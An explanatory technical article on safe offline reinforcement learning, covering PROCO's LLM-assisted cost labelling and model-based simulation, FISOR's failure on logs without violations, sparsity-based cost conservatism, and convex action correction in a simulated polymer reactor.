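A learner cannot learn which states are dangerous from a log that contains no violations. Suppose a safety driver takes over whenever a test car gets too close to a wall, and the recording stops at that moment. The car may already have been unable to stop in time by itself, but the last recorded state has a cost of zero, like every other state in the log.

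FISOR then assigns $h = -1$ to every state, and its update gives every state and action a hazard value of −1. All states count as feasible and all actions pass the hazard condition, so the policy's weights depend only on reward.

*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduced PROCO to supply the missing information. PROCO combines a written description of the safety rule with a learned model of how the system moves. Its training has four steps.

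1. A large language model reads descriptions of the task, the measurements and the safety rule, and writes a short program that labels each state safe or unsafe. The instructions ask it to include some states that are only close to a violation.
2. PROCO trains seven neural networks on the log to predict the next state from the current state and action, and keeps the best five.
3. Starting from logged states, it simulates the current policy's actions with some random noise added. It keeps the simulated transitions that the program labels unsafe.
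4. It relabels the log with the same program, then trains the hazard values on both the logged and the simulated data. It trains the reward values and the policy only on the log.

For simulated data, the hazard update takes the most dangerous of the five predictions $s'_1, \dots, s'_5$:

$$Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\left\{h(s),\; \max_i V_h(s'_i)\right\}$$

A single model that predicts a collision is therefore enough to raise the hazard value, even if the other four predict a safe outcome.

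The simulations last only one step, because prediction errors accumulate over longer ones. The safety margin in the labels makes short simulations more useful. The car in the earlier example is 10 m from a wall and hits it after 14 steps of full braking. If the program also labels the last 2 m before the wall unsafe, the car reaches an unsafe state after 10 steps. However, the margin also lowers the highest feasible speed at this distance from 8.9 m/s to 8 m/s.

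### Writing and checking the safety rule

PROCO tests the program on up to 100 recorded unsafe samples and on the safe log. The program must label every one of the unsafe samples as unsafe, and it must also label between 10% and 30% of the safe log as unsafe. If it fails either test, PROCO gives the language model the result and the model tries again, up to ten times.

In one task, a robot pushes a box while staying at least 0.3 m from hazards and not touching pillars. The language model wrote three versions of the program:

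| Version | Unsafe distance from a hazard | Unsafe distance from a pillar | Share of safe log labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 m | 0.45 m | 2% |
| 2 | 0.60 m | 0.75 m | 40% |
| 3 | 0.45 m | 0.60 m | within 10–30% |

The unsafe samples mattered more for a walking robot with a speed limit of 2.34. A program with a 5% margin below the limit missed two of the 100 unsafe samples, one with a 10% margin missed one, and one with a 15% margin caught them all. The program can miss violations because the robot measures its speed only at the end of each step, when it can be lower than it was during the step. Even with the 15% margin, the 95% upper bound on the share of violations missed is about 3%.

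Labelling 10–30% of the log unsafe is a rule of thumb that suits some logs better than others. If careful operators kept every robot far from danger, labelling even a tenth of the log unsafe would exclude harmless behaviour. If the log consists mainly of near misses, 30% may be too low.

### Does PROCO make policies safe?

Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, 12 with navigating robots and five with speed limits. They removed the unsafe data from each log but kept 100 unsafe samples to check the program. They combined PROCO separately with FISOR, LSPC and CAPS. The CAPS policy proposes several actions and chooses a rewarding one that fits the cost limit.

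| Method | Return alone | Cost alone | Tasks passed alone | Return with PROCO | Cost with PROCO | Tasks passed with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 |
| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 | 0.19 | 1.44 | 8 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 12 |

A policy that simply imitated the logs had an average cost of 4.44 and failed every task. FISOR did much worse. Because it had no violations to learn from, it gave more weight to high-reward actions, however close they came to danger. On CarButton1 it had a cost of 280 per episode, compared with about 3 in the 2024 experiments on the full log.

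PROCO reduces this cost greatly but loses most of the reward. Nine of the tasks also appear in FISOR's original experiments, with the same cost limit of 10. On these nine, FISOR with PROCO was about as safe on average as the original FISOR, which learned from full logs that included real violations, but it earned half the return. Its average cost was 0.36, compared with 0.35 for the original, and its return was 0.15, compared with 0.30.

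The number of passes also overstates how reliably training produces a safe policy. FISOR with PROCO passed 15 tasks, but on four of them (PointGoal1, PointPush1, CarButton2 and CarPush1) the standard deviations across the three training runs imply that at least one of the three policies exceeded the limit.

PROCO helps less with soft-constraint methods. Its simulated data reduced CPQ's average cost from 17.58 to 4.33 and BCQ-Lag's from 8.66 to 3.08, but both methods still failed most tasks. Xue and colleagues take this as evidence that feasibility-based methods suit such logs better.

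### What if the model or the written rule is wrong?

Xue and colleagues removed or changed parts of PROCO in its combination with FISOR:

| Version | Return | Cost | Tasks passed (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PROCO | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 |
| No simulated data | 0.19 | 1.27 | 7 |
| Simulations of five steps | 0.15 | 4.41 | 5 |
| Simulated data also used for reward and policy | 0.05 | 0.58 | 13 |
| No instruction to add a safety margin | 0.17 | 1.51 | 10 |
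| No checks on the program | 0.15 | 1.45 | 8 |

The effect of five-step simulations depends heavily on how accurate the learned model is. On the speed-limit tasks, where the model is relatively accurate, the average cost hardly changed. On the navigation tasks, it rose from 0.79 to 6.18, which is worse than the 4.16 for plain imitation of the log.

Xue and colleagues prove that model errors can't make PROCO less cautious than the method it extends. At every logged state, the hazard value with PROCO is either at least as high as without it or above zero. The five-step experiment is consistent with this, with a lower cost than FISOR alone on all 17 tasks. But FISOR alone is a very weak baseline on these logs, and the policy still failed all 12 navigation tasks. A stronger theorem, that PROCO recognises every infeasible state, assumes that the ensemble's predictions always include the true next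 state. They acknowledge that this is rarely the case.

The quality of the written rule matters too. Allowing more rounds of correction lowered the average cost from 1.45 with none to 0.90 with five and 0.60 with ten. The cost also depended on the language model. OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave almost the same cost, while DeepSeek R1 gave 0.97.

None of these tests starts from a false description. If the description gave the unsafe distance from a hazard as 0.1 m when it is really 0.3 m, the 100 unsafe samples would probably expose the mistake, because many of them would lie between the two distances. Without unsafe samples, the only check is the share of safe data that the program labels unsafe, and a program based on the wrong distance could pass it by adding a larger margin. If the description left out pillars, that check could not reveal it. The main results all use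 the 100 samples, so they apply more clearly to logs with few violations than to logs with none.

PROCO also can't express a rule about something the robot doesn't measure or can't infer, and it doesn't yet work with camera images. The language model is optional, however. Xue and colleagues point out that a human expert could write the program and correct it using the same checks.

### Less data, or fewer violations?

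A small log and a log with few violations cause different problems. Zheng and colleagues trained FISOR and several rival methods on half and on a tenth of the usual data. With a tenth, all the rivals failed badly, while FISOR became slightly less safe but stayed within the cost limit. The researchers attribute FISOR's result to training its values and policy separately.

Xue and colleagues reduced only the unsafe part of the data. With 10% of the unsafe data, FISOR's average cost was about 6.9, and it passed only one or two of the 17 tasks. Its average cost stayed between 6.75 and 7.05 when they repeated the test with three random selections of unsafe data, so an unlucky selection doesn't explain the failure. With PROCO, the average cost was about 0.75, and 11 tasks passed each time.

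The two experiments suggest that FISOR depends more on the share of violations than on the amount of data, provided that the smaller logs of Zheng and colleagues had the same mix of safe and unsafe data as the full ones. The comparison is tentative because the experiments used different tasks. This interpretation does fit FISOR's reversed expectile, which classes a state as infeasible only when more than about 27% of the logged actions there lead to an immediate violation. Removing most of the unsafe actions while keeping the safe ones can move a dangerous state below that threshold.

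Xue and colleagues also ran tests with 20%, 50% and 100% of the unsafe data. PROCO had a much lower cost than FISOR when unsafe data were scarce. With all the unsafe data, PROCO still had a lower cost but FISOR earned more reward, so the choice between them depends on how much one values safety relative to reward. PROCO's own cost rose somewhat with more unsafe data, probably because its policy imitates the logged actions and more of them were unsafe.

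Another approach is to assume that cost estimates are too low wherever the log is thin. Cho and Sun (2024), in *Sparsity-based Safety Conservatism for Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning*, examined a small random problem with 50 states and four actions. The largest errors in estimated cost were in combinations of state and action that the log rarely contained. They therefore multiply the cost of each combination by

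$$1 + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n(s,a)}}$$

where $n(s,a)$ is the number of times it appears in the log. At $\alpha = 1$, this doubles the cost of an action seen once but adds only 10% to that of an action seen 100 times. In continuous tasks, where exact states rarely repeat, they group similar states into clusters and increase the cost more in clusters whose states are spread far apart.

This correction is simple and needs no model of the system. But multiplying a cost of zero by any factor still gives zero, so it can't help with a log that contains no violations.

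### When the real system differs from the log

Even a large and balanced log can mislead a learner if the system changes. Suppose the log comes from a dry road, where the car travelling at 8 m/s can stop 2 m short of the wall. On a wet road, the same car might brake at only 3 m/s² and hit the wall at 2 m/s. Unless the car measures the state of the road, its hazard value is still −2. Slow sensors or brakes could also use up the 2 m margin, even on a dry road.

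The main tests of FISOR, FAWAC, LSPC and FOCAL run each policy in the simulator that produced its log, as do PROCO's tests, so they can't reveal this problem. PROCO's safety margin would help with small changes, but the 2 m margin in the earlier example would still allow a speed of 8 m/s, which is too fast for the wet road.

There is little evidence from real equipment. In the notes to FISOR's code, Zheng and colleagues list cooling data centres, avoiding collisions and generating safety-critical scenarios as practical uses. They don't state whether the algorithm controlled physical equipment, how long it ran, what safeguards it had or how many violations occurred. The list shows interest in using FISOR outside the benchmark, but provides no evidence about how safe the algorithm is there.

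### Correcting actions in a chemical reactor

Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) give a more detailed industrial example in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*. They studied a reactor that releases heat as it makes polymer. At about 365 K, the reaction can speed up uncontrollably. The reactor was simulated, although several of the researchers worked at Shell.

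Every half hour, the policy adjusts the temperature of the cooling jacket and the feed of the chemical that starts the reaction. It must start the reactor and switch between two grades of polymer, made at 350 K and 355 K. For each of the three scenarios, the log contains 100 runs of 100 simulated hours, produced by standard industrial controllers with randomly chosen settings. Controllers with cautious settings sometimes failed to reach the target in time, while those with aggressive settings risked a runaway reaction.

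Durkin and colleagues trained policies by imitation and by implicit Q-learning. Both had trouble near the target, where they could settle at slightly wrong values. To correct this, they trained a separate network to estimate the cost $\hat c(s,a)$ of each action. When the policy proposes an action, the controller changes it in the direction that lowers the estimated cost:

$$a \leftarrow a - \eta\, \nabla_a \hat c(s,a)$$

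where $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose the estimated cost is $2 + (a-1)^2$ and the policy proposes $a = 3$. With $\eta = 0.1$, the controller uses $a = 2.6$ instead, which lowers the estimate from 6 to 4.56. A version that also uses the curvature of the cost would go straight to the minimum at $a = 1$.

The network is *input convex*, which means that in any given state its estimated cost is a convex function of the action. A convex function has no local minima above its global minimum, so a small enough correction step always lowers the estimate unless it is already at its minimum. The correction works with any trained policy without retraining.

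However, a lower estimated cost doesn't necessarily mean a lower true cost. In the scenario that switches back to 350 K, the convex network had an average error of 2.20, compared with 0.47 for an ordinary network of the same size. For scale, a reactor at the outer edge of the target zone, 2 kg/m³ and 1 K from its targets, has a cost of 3.

Convexity is also a poor assumption for some safety problems. If a car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, the cost is low for steering to either side and high for steering down the middle. No convex function has this shape, because its value in the middle can't exceed the average of its values at the two sides. The correction could therefore steer a car back toward an obstacle it was safely passing.

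Durkin and colleagues report that offline learning can outperform traditional control, particularly with the correction, and remain stable in all three scenarios. But their cost function measures how far the polymer concentration and temperature are from their targets, not whether a runaway reaction will follow. It is the same for a reactor 5 K too cold as for one 5 K too hot, although only the hot one is closer to a runaway. Apart from the correction, the safeguards they describe are fixed limits on the feed and the coolant temperature.

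Their simulator adds noise to the measurements and hides two of the chemical concentrations from the policy, a realistic difficulty that the usual benchmarks lack. But the same simulator produced the logs, so the experiment doesn't test what happens if a sensor becomes less accurate after training. Durkin and colleagues recommend learning from real plant data because simulators rarely capture a plant's full behaviour, and that argument applies equally to testing a policy in a simulator.
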